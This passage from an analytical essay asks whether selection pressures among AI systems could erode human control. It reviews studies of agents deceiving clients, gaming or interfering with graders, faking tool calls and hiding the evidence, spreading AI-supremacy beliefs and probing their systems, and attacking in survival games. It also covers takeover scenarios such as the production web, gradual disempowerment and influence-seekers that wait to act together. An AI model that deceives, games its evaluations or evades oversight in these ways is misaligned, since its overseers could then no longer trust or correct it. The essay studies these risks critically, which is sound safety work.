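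The collapse happened because agents that wrote longer answers went bankrupt sooner. An agent that writes 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. At 160 tokens, the average at the end, it loses 60 units a round and lasts until the seventeenth. Working through a long multiplication takes tokens, so agents that skipped the working lasted longer. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from the same founder. This never happened in runs without selection.

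This is blind selection of an unwanted trait in a system whose builders set every price. A wrong answer earned the same as a right one. Wrong answers spread because they went along with shorter working, which saved money, and the agents needed no foresight. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a known link, between accuracy and the length of the working, to show the effect, but real markets may contain links that nobody has noticed.

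But getting sums wrong doesn't give an agent any power. The third premise needs a similar link between what customers pay for and what makes a system hard to control, and this experiment doesn't show one. Its customers were also unusually undemanding, since they paid for any answer, right or wrong. The market with fines for mistakes ended up with agents that were nearly always right.

### Training models to win an audience

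Experiments on persuasion bear more directly on influence than experiments on arithmetic do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. Each model wrote two versions of a message, such as a sales pitch for a phone case, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most customers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons for choosing.

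A language model simulated the customers by playing different characters, and another model checked the messages for falsehoods and other problems. The figures here are the percentages of messages the second model flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
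| Populist campaign language | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| False claims in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| False claims on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

El and Zou emphasize relative increases, including a 188.6% rise in false claims on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. The same training reduced Llama's false claims, even though its posts became more popular. Most of the other changes are small, but nearly all are in the same direction, and they occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

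The training changed the models' weights, so any copy of a trained model would inherit the new behaviour. However, the selection was between messages, not competing models, and some of the change may have nothing to do with what customers wanted. When El and Zou trained Qwen on the preferred pitches alone, without the customers' reasons, the share of pitches containing misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but the trained model beat the original in only 50.08% of comparisons, barely more than chance.

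The study also tested real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). So training against simulated customers can produce text that real people prefer too. The extra dishonesty can explain very little of that advantage, because it affected only about three pitches in a thousand.

### Behaviour that was there from the start

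The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* might look like stronger evidence. They competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had information about its real abilities, but the client saw only its claims. After one session, an agent reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions. The Qwen agent that was allowed to deceive raised its success rate from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more falsehoods than before.

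Yet all six models tested made false claims in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions before they rewrote their instructions, even when those instructions didn't mention deception. They rewrote them only once, and there was no population in which some agents left more descendants than others. It is worrying that the agents learned to lie more effectively, but their habit of lying to win contracts didn't come from selection between bidders.

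Survival games raise the same difficulty. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) put 16 agents on a grid where they could gather food, trade, move or attack one another. An agent died when its food ran out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose every agent's actions, with no advice on strategy. Attacks made up 9–14% of actions even under moderate pressure. When food was easiest to keep, two runs of 60 turns produced 76 and 85 attacks, and only three or four agents survived.

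In another version, survival was easy and agents competed for mates instead. Half could propose reproduction and the other half could accept or refuse. There were no attacks in 40 turns, and 12 agents were alive at the end. The run produced only three offspring, too few to show whether mate choice breeds gentler agents. The offspring inherited a blend of their parents' scores for qualities such as strength and speed, but the same unchanged language model still made the decisions.

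That version was also a single run, with a smaller grid and new options, including sending messages. Any of these differences could have affected the result. The peaceful agents were responding to a different situation. The two games show how strongly surroundings can draw out or suppress aggression in one model. The choice of model may matter just as much, since Pasichnyk cites an earlier study in which GPT-4o and Gemini attacked more than 80% of the time when resources were scarce.

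*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that agents in a similar world reproduced without being instructed to, and that their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. The paper suggests an intrinsic drive to reproduce. A simpler explanation is that language models are trained on a great deal of text about living things, and so predict that a creature with spare energy and the option to reproduce will usually do so. Such a drive could still be dangerous in an agent able to copy itself, because selection could then act on it, even though selection did not create it.

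### Ideas bred to spread

Unlike these experiments, *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) rewarded spreading itself. It bred prompts for their ability to pass a belief from one agent to another. A language model varied the prompts over successive generations and received a score for how well each one had spread. The researchers directed this selection, but blind selection would reward the same ability in a population of self-spreading ideas.

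The test used a team of six agents. Five worked on a shared coding project, and the sixth carried the evolved prompt and could only send messages. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly argued for the belief when the test ended. Some beliefs were harmless, such as a passion for whale welfare, but others were that one country should be supreme or that AI should be supreme over humans.

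In one run, agents abandoned their coding to serve the cause of AI supremacy, recorded that they belonged to a "sovereign network", and began probing the system they were running on. The text that caused this had spread through the team by prompting each agent that received it to pass it on. Of all the experiments, this run came closest to showing an inherited trait that diverts agents from their assigned work.

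The harmful beliefs also generally spread less well than the harmless ones. Belief in AI supremacy took hold in Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass the belief on, it seldom reached the rest. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, and they expect larger and more capable groups of agents to strain those defences more.

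The prompts also tended to acquire the same style, whatever belief they carried, with frequent references to consciousness, persistence, mirrors, echoes and "resonance". Papadopoulos and colleagues call this style a "viral persona" and think it may arise because models already associate such language with the spread of ideas. This finding is also relevant to events outside the laboratory.

### Personas that users copied

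For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read hundreds of Reddit accounts of people who believed they had awakened a conscious being in their chatbot. The chatbots' personas had similar preoccupations, especially with spirals, recursion and their own awareness, and they encouraged users to help more of them emerge.

Users did this partly by sharing "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also kept "spores", longer records for bringing back a particular persona in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5 and found that about half produced the right sort of persona. The text can therefore outlast the model that first wrote it, and a persona copied this way at least sometimes resembles the original.

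The number of people involved is uncertain. In the discussion below the post, Lopez mentioned 115 recorded cases and guessed that the total was from about 2,000 to tens of thousands. The recorded cases come from people who posted in public, often in forums devoted to the subject, so they are weak evidence of how common the experience is among chatbot users.

It is harder to say whether the personas *evolved*. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp increase at the start of April. The great majority began on GPT-4o, and Lopez suspects that an update to that model on 27 March caused the increase. If so, the developer's change started the phenomenon, and selection among seeds could only have come afterwards. The personas' shared style doesn't prove common descent either, because the prompts in the mind-virus experiment developed a similar style while carrying quite different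 beliefs.

One commenter thought the users might be acting out of misguided kindness towards beings they believed were suffering, which would make "parasite" the wrong word. Another argued that real evolution would require the conversations to enter the training data of later models, and asked how much that was happening. Some users posted manifestos to influence later models in this way, but their intent is not evidence that they succeeded.

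*Persona Parasitology* answers the first doubt by arguing that the pattern of text is what replicates, and that the persona is more like a symptom. On this view, a persona could be sincerely kind and still belong to a pattern that spreads at its users' expense. The essay also predicts that patterns relying on a long private relationship will do less harm than those that only need a user to post them widely, because the first kind need the user to stay well enough to continue.

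The essay also proposes a test. If selection is strong, distinct strains should develop for different websites and kinds of user, so personas that still look much alike in late 2026 would count against strong selection. The essay allows that there may have been too few generations for strains to form, and that people can mix pieces of text so freely that no strain stays separate for long. Settling the question would require family trees of seeds and counts of how often people reused each seed, which Lopez's collection of cases does not include.

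The effects on people are better documented than the evolution. Users devoted their accounts to posting a persona's writing, founded forums for it and campaigned for its rights. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and the users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. Claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, but it is unclear from the logs whether the claims prolonged the conversations or resulted from their length. Because the study sought out people who had been harmed, these percentages do not describe ordinary use.

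This influence was personal and sometimes severe, but it gave the personas no lasting control over money, computers or institutions. Lopez found plans to replace human civilization among the personas' writings and thought the plans very silly. The companies that make the models could also still change them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 flattered and escalated much less than GPT-4o, and disagreed more often, in 20-turn test conversations with a simulated user in the summer of 2025.

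So far, the evidence for selection and the evidence for influence come mostly from different systems. Selection clearly changed the arithmetic agents and very probably improved the coding agents, but neither gained influence over people. The chatbot personas did gain influence over some of their users, but a software update and the users' own beliefs might explain that without selection.

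## The objection that selection is too slow

The argument's fourth premise is that blind selection works fast enough to matter. A sceptic can accept that selection favours influence-gaining traits and still expect it to have no significant effect for centuries. In the arithmetic market that charged for text, agents that did not write out their working took over within 25 rounds, but the rounds were short and agents that wrote too much soon went bankrupt. A bank does not fail because its software is slightly too easy to switch off, and companies replace frontier models far less often than agents were replaced in that market.

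### How long a rare trait takes to catch up

Suppose a variant starts out rare but grows slightly faster than its rival. If its advantage stays the same, the ratio between the two rises by the same factor in every generation. The time the variant needs to draw level is then the logarithm of its initial disadvantage divided by its growth advantage:

t = ln(1/z) / a

Here z is the variant's starting number divided by its rival's, and a is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it outgrows the rival each generation. For a variant that starts as 1 in 10,000 and gains 5% a generation, the formula gives 9.21 / 0.0488, or about 189 generations. That is 189 years at one generation a year and about six months at one a day. Lo and Zhao derive a version of the formula for AI lineages that face random failures and prove that the expected time cannot be shorter than this.

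| Advantage per generation | Generations to draw level from 1 in 10,000 | At one a year | At one every three months | At one a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 926 | 926 years | 231 years | 2.5 years |
| 5% | 189 | 189 years | 47 years | 6 months |
| 50% | 23 | 23 years | 6 years | 23 days |

The size of the advantage matters much more than how rare the trait is at first. With a 5% advantage, a variant that starts as one in a million needs only 94 more generations to reach the same share as one that starts as 1 in 10,000. A trait may also be common from the start, especially if it is a by-product of ordinary product design. The record-keeping trait in the earlier example began in 20% of deployments with a 50% advantage and passed half the population in four generations.

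The sceptic has a good case for frontier models. Lo and Zhao put one cycle of training and deployment at three months to a year. At that pace, there were 8 to 32 generations between OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018 and the models of 2026. A 5% advantage would have raised a trait from 1 in 10,000 to at most 5 in 10,000. The advantage would also have had to persist through every change that developers made to their designs, data and training methods.

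Prompts, memories and agent files can go through a generation in a day, but short generations speed up selection only if the trait affects survival or copying in each one. The six-month figure assumes that the trait gains 5% *every day*, which over a year multiplies its ratio to its rival by about 54 million. If the trait gains only 5% a year, its advantage is about 0.013% per daily round of copying, and it still takes 189 years to become as common as its rival. An effect in every generation is plausible for a prompt whose whole effect is to make people pass it on. It is less plausible for a trait that makes a system hard to remove, because customers do not reconsider their suppliers every day.

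### Selection compared with learning and search

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao compare how fast three kinds of evolution adapt a population to a permanent change in its environment. Each individual takes one of two actions, and in any generation only one of the two produces offspring. The chance that the first action produces offspring rises from 40% to 60%. After this change, a lineage grows fastest in the long run if 60% of its members take the first action. If they all took the same action, the lineage would die out the first time that action failed. At the start, one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already takes the first action 60% of the time, while everyone else still takes it 40% of the time.

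Lo and Zhao measure poor adaptation by how much less a population grows than it would with the best possible behaviour. This loss is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from that behaviour, so closing about nine tenths of the distance removes 99% of the loss.

With selection alone, no lineage changes its behaviour, so the population adapts only as the rare lineage replaces the common one. The rare lineage grows about 8% faster per generation, so by the formula the two are equal in size after about 114 generations. It takes about 27 more to reduce the other lineage to a tenth of the population. The total of 141 is close to the average of 145 in Lo and Zhao's simulations. If no lineage had the better behaviour at the start, selection without mutation would never produce it.

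With inherited learning, the poorly adapted lineage closes a tenth of its remaining distance each generation and passes on the improvement. After 22 generations it has closed nine tenths of the original distance, whether or not the rare lineage exists.

Agents that search for their own improvements go further. In each generation, they try a variant that closes a random fraction of the distance, up to half, and then learn as before. They need 6.2 generations on average, or 3.9 if they try ten variants per generation and an outside evaluator picks the best.

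| How the population adapts | Generations to remove 99% of the loss | At three months each | At twelve months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 | 36 years | 145 years |
| With inherited learning | 22 | 5.5 years | 22 years |
| With learning and search, one variant | 6.2 | 1.6 years | 6.2 years |
| With learning and search, ten variants | 3.9 | 1 year | 3.9 years |

These figures depend on settings that Lo and Zhao chose for illustration. If learning closed less than about 7.8% of the distance per generation, selection alone would be faster in the long run. In the model, every attempt at improvement goes in the right direction, whereas changes made by real coding agents broke nearly as many tasks as they fixed.

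### Two estimates of how fast helpfulness would erode

Lo and Zhao's other model, in which AI lineages help humans partly as insurance against shared failures, gives two further estimates that seem to conflict. In one set of simulations, humans penalize unhelpful behaviour and reward helpful behaviour for 40 generations, then stop. Lo and Zhao measured how long the average share of helpful activity then took to come within five percentage points of the share that selection favours. The median was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations in the three cases they tried, which is at least 150 years even at three months a generation.

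The other estimate is for a world where humans give no rewards and help all AI systems equally after a failure. If helping reduces a lineage's growth by 5%, a lineage that always helps shrinks by 5% each generation relative to one that never helps. After 50 generations, which would take between 12.5 and 50 years, its relative size has fallen about thirteenfold.

The two estimates measure different things: the relative growth of unhelpful lineages and the average share of helpful activity. Suppose unhelpful lineages start as 1 in 10,000. A thirteenfold relative gain takes them to about 13 in 10,000, which barely changes the average. In the simulations, human control makes unhelpful lineages this kind of rare minority before it ends. If we ignore the rewards and the disadvantage of helping, a 30% penalty repeated for 40 generations reduces a lineage to less than a millionth of its former relative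 size.

Selection is also weaker in the simulations. Humans still restore helpful systems more often after a failure, so selection favours a mixture of helpful and unhelpful behaviour. Policies close to the best mixture do almost as well. With the earlier example's figures (a 5% chance of failure, a 10% cost of helping, perfect targeting and no self-repair), helping half the time is best. It outgrows always helping by about 1.7% a generation, but helping 60% of the time by only 0.09%. The population therefore moves away from always helping fairly steadily, then approaches the best mixture very slowly.

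If humans needed a larger share of AI activity to be helpful than selection favours, they would be in danger well before the population settled. In the world of indiscriminate help, if one system in ten is already unhelpful and humans need a third of AI activity to be helpful, the overtaking formula implies that helpful activity falls below that level after about 57 generations, or 14 to 57 years. If only one system in 10,000 is unhelpful at the start, this takes 193 generations, or 48 to 193 years.

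Slow selection can be dangerous because its effects are hard to notice early. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, helpful activity still averaged at least 87% over the first 50 generations after control ended, but in one of the three cases it was falling toward 20%, too little for humans to survive in the model. People who checked during those generations would have found AI mostly helpful and might have decided that control had been unnecessary.

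### How quickly markets replace firms

These models can be checked against real firms, which competition has been sorting for a long time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) recorded 310,000 permanent closures of American business sites in the second quarter of 2025, about 3% of the roughly 9.5 million private sites. The closures eliminated 923,000 jobs, about three per site and less than 1% of private employment, so most of this turnover happens among very small businesses.

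New sites are the most likely to close. Of those that opened in the year to March 2013, 79.6% survived one year, 50.6% five years and 34.7% ten, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The five-year rate was similar, at 51.6%, for businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 (Axios, 2025). These figures count places of work rather than companies, so a shop closed by a chain counts as a death even if the company carries on.

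High turnover alone does not show that selection is changing anything, because the new shops may be just like the old ones. Economists therefore measure how much productivity growth comes from better businesses replacing worse ones. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) found in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* that such replacement accounted for virtually all productivity growth in American retail in the 1990s.

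Newer figures are lower. *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade* (Smith, Blackwood and colleagues, 2024) attributes about 80% of retail productivity growth between 1987 and 1997 to the opening and closing of stores. The share fell to 58% in the next decade and 57% in the one after. Most of the gain from openings came from existing firms that added stores. New firms contributed about a tenth of total growth in the first decade and slightly reduced growth in the last. *Productivity slowdown and firm demographics* (Alais and Scott, 2025) also finds that replacement contributed a shrinking share in France between 2003 and 2022, because new firms had become less and less productive.

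Selection among businesses can account for most of the improvement in an industry, but it takes decades. National chains transformed American retail, yet their share of stores rose only from 18% in 1987 to 31% in 2017, according to Smith and colleagues' figures. The ratio of chain stores to all other stores therefore grew by about 2.4% a year. At that rate, a form of business that started as one store in 10,000 would need almost 400 years to make up half of all stores. Store numbers may understate the chains' gains, since their stores can be larger. Managers also planned where to open each store, so the process was not blind at every step.

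AI-run firms might spread much faster if their owners could copy them whole. But a copied firm would still need customers, and it would drive out its rivals only as fast as their customers switched to it.

### The conflict between speed and blindness

Selection contributes very little to the speed of searching agents, so the 6.2 generations they need don't resolve the objection that 145 is too slow. As a lineage learns, it comes to behave like the better-adapted lineage, so selection has less and less difference to act on. In Lo and Zhao's model, the population's long-run speed of adaptation depends only on learning and search.

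Defenders of the selection argument must therefore either accept that blind selection is slow for frontier models or rely on intelligent search. Intelligent search compares possible changes and chooses the better ones, so in that respect it isn't blind. Boudry and Friederich doubt for the same reason that a self-improving AI would undergo blind selection at all.

Defenders can reply that designing a variant is different from choosing which aims survive. An engineer, human or artificial, might redesign an agent to write better software without asking whether it also resists replacement. Harris's self-designing programs could work the same way. Intelligence would then produce the variants, but possibly without anyone choosing among their aims.

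The reply works only if aims persist while abilities change. Harris points out that advanced AI systems may design descendants that have little in common with their parents after a single generation. If a redesign replaces the aims too, earlier selection has no lasting effect on them.

Even if aims do persist, intelligent design can make an aim common quickly but largely leaves to chance which aim that will be. Suppose a clever redesign gives an agent a 50% advantage, and the agent happens to have some aim that its descendants inherit. The aim then spreads from 1 in 10,000 to half the population in 23 generations, whether it is harmless or dangerous. An aim that gives only a 5% advantage of its own still needs 189 generations to spread that far by itself.

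The exception is a search whose target rewards influence. If developers measure how much an agent gets done without human help, a search for higher scores will find agents that work around people, and will do so at the speed of search. In Lo and Zhao's analysis of the general case, agents given a mistaken target approach it as fast as they would approach the right one.

Selection can correct the mistake in the model, but slowly. Suppose the best behaviour is to take the first action 60% of the time, as before, but the evaluator's target is 55%. Searching agents cover nine tenths of the distance to 55% in about six generations. The rare lineage that behaves correctly then has an advantage of only about 0.5% a generation, so it needs roughly 1,800 generations to become as common as the others. "Best" here means only that the behaviour leaves the most successors, so selection would correct an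 error that harmed people only if the error also reduced the AI system's number of copies.

So a process can be both fast and blind if the search is guided towards what the evaluator measures and nothing in the process responds to what the measure leaves out. After only two modifications in its lineage, the coding agent removed the markers used to detect its faked tool calls. This defends the fourth premise for some traits, but selection among AI systems now plays a smaller part in the argument, because most of the danger comes from a powerful search with a bad target. The argument also depends more on the second premise, because someone sets that target and could change it.

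### Whether strategists or misuse would come first

Slow selection matters less if something else takes power from humans in the meantime. Some AI systems already act strategically in the limited sense of choosing actions for their consequences. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test of AI capabilities at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into working out how their grader operated, deceiving it or interfering with it. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face's live systems.

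The agents behaved this way after at most a few dozen generations of frontier models, far too few for a small market advantage to have made a rare trait common. The behavior more likely came from training, which is where Christiano's evolved strategists arise, so the objection about speed has little force against his version. It is a strong objection to a version in which strategists emerge only after long competition between released systems.

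Deliberate misuse doesn't require generations of selection, because a person who wants to seize power can direct an existing system to help. It also requires less of the AI than a takeover the AI plans itself, since the person supplies the aim and can do any planning the system does badly. Misuse is therefore more likely to come first, although an AI able to plan its own takeover would not need a human with bad intentions.

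Either one could also speed up blind selection. If a criminal released agents that copied themselves onto stolen computers, no developer would control their reproduction, and a generation might last a day or less. A trait that helped an agent avoid deletion or find another machine could affect its success in every generation. If the trait gave a 5% daily advantage, it would spread from one agent in 10,000 to half of them in about six months.

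## The objection that selection cannot coordinate

Selection could spread a trait from one agent in 10,000 to half of them in six months without coordinating the agents. They would still compete for the same computers and customers, with no common plan. The argument's fifth premise is that the effects of selection add up even without coordination, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

Seizing power usually requires many participants to act at the same time. Suppose a takeover needs 20 AI systems to act on the same day, and each independently acts on one day in 100. The chance that all 20 act on a given day is 1 in 10⁴⁰. Selection cannot improve those odds beforehand, because a system that moves early and alone is likely to be replaced, and a readiness to join in does not lead to more copies of a system until a takeover has succeeded. Blind selection has no foresight, so it cannot get around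 this problem as a plotter could.

Competitors may also keep one another in check. A company that catches a rival's AI cheating customers has a strong incentive to publicize it. Boudry notes that evolutionary arms races rarely end in permanent victory for one side, and he expects people to use docile AI to hunt down feral AI. On this view, a world with many selfish systems might be safer than a world with one.

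### The production web

All of this assumes that humans lose power in something like a coup. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a slower way to lose it. He tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or machine is the cause.

In one story, software companies sell assistants that recommend business decisions. Managers find the software can run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction and utilities close deals faster than others, so they trade more and more with one another. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that can run without outside input, and the last workers leave with generous retirement packages.

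Goods become so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm to consumers. Board members start to wonder whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need, but humans have lost control long before that.

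Critch then changes the middle of the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, so the strict ones relax theirs. Both versions end the same way as the original. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to talk the whole group into eating elsewhere than to talk one person out of going.

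Competition keeps the production web on course in the same way, because it rewards faster production, whoever achieves it. The 1 in 10⁴⁰ calculation no longer applies, because the companies don't have to act on the same day. If 20 companies each hand their decisions to AI at some point in a decade, all 20 will have done so by the end of it, without needing to know each other's plans.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds a reason why such steps are hard to reverse. Once AI-run operations set the pace, a company needs more AI to keep up with them, and switching the systems off would take away people's livelihoods. An army that switched its systems off would give up its defences.

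The stories illustrate the idea, but Critch wrote every version to end the same way, so the shared ending is no evidence that real economies would turn out the same way. He also points out that such processes can be good for people, and that companies have sometimes competed to meet higher standards.

### Whether a loyal firm could keep up

Christiano raised the main difficulty in the discussion under Critch's post. A firm whose AI is loyal to its shareholders can automate as fully as its rivals, trade in the same web and reinvest just as much. He argued that competition forces firms to produce efficiently but doesn't determine what the owners eventually do with the proceeds. He also asked why a loyal AI chief executive would not explain to the board where things were heading.

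Critch answered that the board would already have given up those conversations. A company moves more slowly when its directors meet regularly to check that the AI is still doing what they want, so they cut back on these meetings, perhaps after the AI has warned them about the delay. Each board wishes all the others would stop cutting back, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make one harder to reach. Christiano considers an AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they really want a clear case of misalignment, so in his view better alignment would prevent this outcome.

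Much of this depends on what human supervision costs. Christiano imagines an economy where people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves 95%. He says that person's share falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is only 31%.) People could evidently spend a good deal on themselves and still keep most of their influence.

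Critch is more worried about speed than about spending. If consulting humans slows a firm's growth by a fifth, the firm grows about 1,600-fold while its rivals grow 10,000-fold, so its size relative to theirs falls to 16% of what it was. A loyal firm can keep up if supervision slows its growth by a few per cent, but not if it slows it by a fifth. Neither of them had a measurement of this slowdown. It presumably depends on whether a small team can check an AI in two days or needs months, and on whether checking gets harder as the AI becomes more capable.

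Critch also claimed, more boldly, that the production-minded parts of rival societies would cooperate better than the societies themselves could, because "produce more" is a simpler aim to share than human values. Christiano asked for an example and pointed out that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, so selection would work against it. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but loyal firms could make that bargain too. The original objection seems right on this point, and the production web is more believable as a story about companies that only compete.

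### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of process in more detail, starting with why institutions serve people. People have some explicit control over institutions through voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. AI can remove that need even while people still vote and choose what to buy.

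The economy is the simplest case. Employers pay wages because they need labour, and those wages give workers a say in what the economy produces. If AI does the work for less, people lose both their income and their influence over production. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts an intermediate stage in which people compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. Such teams could win by being more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well than the work of people alone.

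Culture has also depended on people, because ideas could keep spreading only if they left their carriers healthy enough to work and to pass them on. An ideology that told its followers to stop eating, for example, would soon have none left. If AI systems come to write, recommend and repeat most of what circulates, an idea can keep spreading even if it harms people.

States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that taxes automated companies and relies on AI officials and automated weapons has much less to fear from a tax strike or a mutiny. It could still hold elections, but citizens would have less power to make it respect the results.

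Kulveit and colleagues argue that the losses reinforce one another, since economic power shapes laws and opinions, and both of these shape the economy. The total loss depends heavily on how strong this effect is. Suppose that each unit of influence people lose in one area leads them to lose another 0.6 units elsewhere, then 0.36, and so on. The total loss is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 units. If resistance cancels two thirds of each knock-on loss, the ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the total to 1.25 units. If the ratio is 1 or more, the losses never level off. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate this ratio.

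Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that their account contains only feedback that makes matters worse. Its people slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, quarrel about it and organize. That is a fair criticism of a forecast. It is a weaker criticism of the claim that the losses could add up without a plan, because opposition also has to add up, and it needs coordination more than market competition does. (Whether people would manage it is a separate objection.)

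Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) disputes the economic argument. Wages may vanish, but the income from AI's work would go to the AI's human owners. Loyal AI could invest people's money as well as anyone else's. Even if AI systems earned wages of their own, they could copy themselves until competition pushed those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax the rest. People with money would also still decide which culture sells. Davidson expects great inequality, and possibly extreme concentration of power, but not the disempowerment of everyone.

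Kulveit replies that someone can nominally own something without controlling it. Britain collects its taxes in the name of the king, who once had a large say in them and now has almost none. A person who lives on investments also depends on the state to enforce property rights, and cannot go back to work if it stops. But as another participant in the discussion objected, English kings lost their powers through civil war, an execution and a second overthrow, not through unnoticed drift, so the royal example supports Kulveit's argument less than it first appears to.

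The dispute matters for the definition of catastrophic influence. If a few dozen politicians and executives still direct the AI systems, most people have lost power, but some humans can still correct the course of their societies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Davidson doubts that competition would make such a small group give up its own power, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn it. He guesses that all humans losing power to AI whose alignment is technically solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

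Davidson then tries to build the best case for the other side and finds it better than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. AI that flatters its users, and quietly spends some resources on pointless aims of its own, gives those users an edge over other people. The users adopt beliefs that justify using it, such as that the distant future doesn't matter. People who see the problem tend to found fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Nobody in this story seeks to disempower humanity, and the AI isn't plotting to do so either. But the story requires AI to stay mildly misaligned for years while millions of capable AI systems work on alignment, and Davidson thinks that state may be unstable.

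### Systems that fail together

Gradual loss does not require systems to act simultaneously. But separate systems can also act at the same time without any agreement, if the same event sets them all off. *What failure looks like* describes how this might happen. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack pushes a few automated systems into conditions their training did not cover. Their failures make the disturbance worse, which causes more systems to fail and frightens people into making mistakes.

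A shared weakness can cause such a cascade. If the 20 systems that each misbehave on one day in 100 all run on the same model, and the same kind of input triggers the misbehavior, all 20 will misbehave together on one day in 100, although no single system has become less reliable. Ordinary software failed this way in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in several countries. Technicians could repair the machines by hand, and most services came back within days.

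Systems that share nothing can still fail together if they react to one another. In a story that Critch calls a "flash war", two countries each set up automatic retaliation to deter the other. One detection system malfunctions, and both sides carry out their threats. The sum for reinforcing losses also applies here. If each failure causes 0.5 more failures on average, one initial failure leads to a total of two. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 1 or above only the number of systems limits it.

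A cascade therefore needs either a weakness that many important systems share or links that spread failures faster than people can repair them. Christiano adds that society must depend on the systems too heavily to do without them. He also thinks that people who deal promptly with small failures might never see a medium-sized one as a warning.

Even then, a collapse would not necessarily give AI systems influence, because a cascade that wrecked the machines might put people back in charge, though only after terrible harm. Christiano's version ends differently because some of the systems are influence-seekers, which behave well only until recovery looks impossible. That moment comes for all of them at once, so they can act together without communicating if they judge the same public event similarly.

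Copies of one model might well agree on when to act, whereas rival models could disagree, and those that acted too soon would expose themselves. But systems that wait for the right time to act are strategic agents. This part of Christiano's story therefore supports the reading in which selection produces strategists. On the reading without strategists, the cascade is only an accident.

### Humans and AI as a single unit

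The human body is a more direct answer to the claim that selection cannot coordinate. Selection built it from trillions of cells that divide, move and die in ways that serve the whole, though no cell has a plan. Biologists call it a major evolutionary transition in individuality when things that used to reproduce separately become parts of something that reproduces as a whole. Other examples are genes joining into chromosomes, one microbe coming to live inside another, and some insects forming colonies in which most members never breed.

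Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks whether humans and AI could make the same kind of transition. "Autogenic" means that one partner came from within the other's lineage, as AI comes from people. For the transition to occur, the combination must itself vary, leave descendants and pass its traits on to them, so mutual dependence between the partners isn't enough. Today's AI systems mostly fail this test. They persist and improve, and they may influence which people do well, but a person and a chatbot don't reproduce as a pair to create similar pairs.

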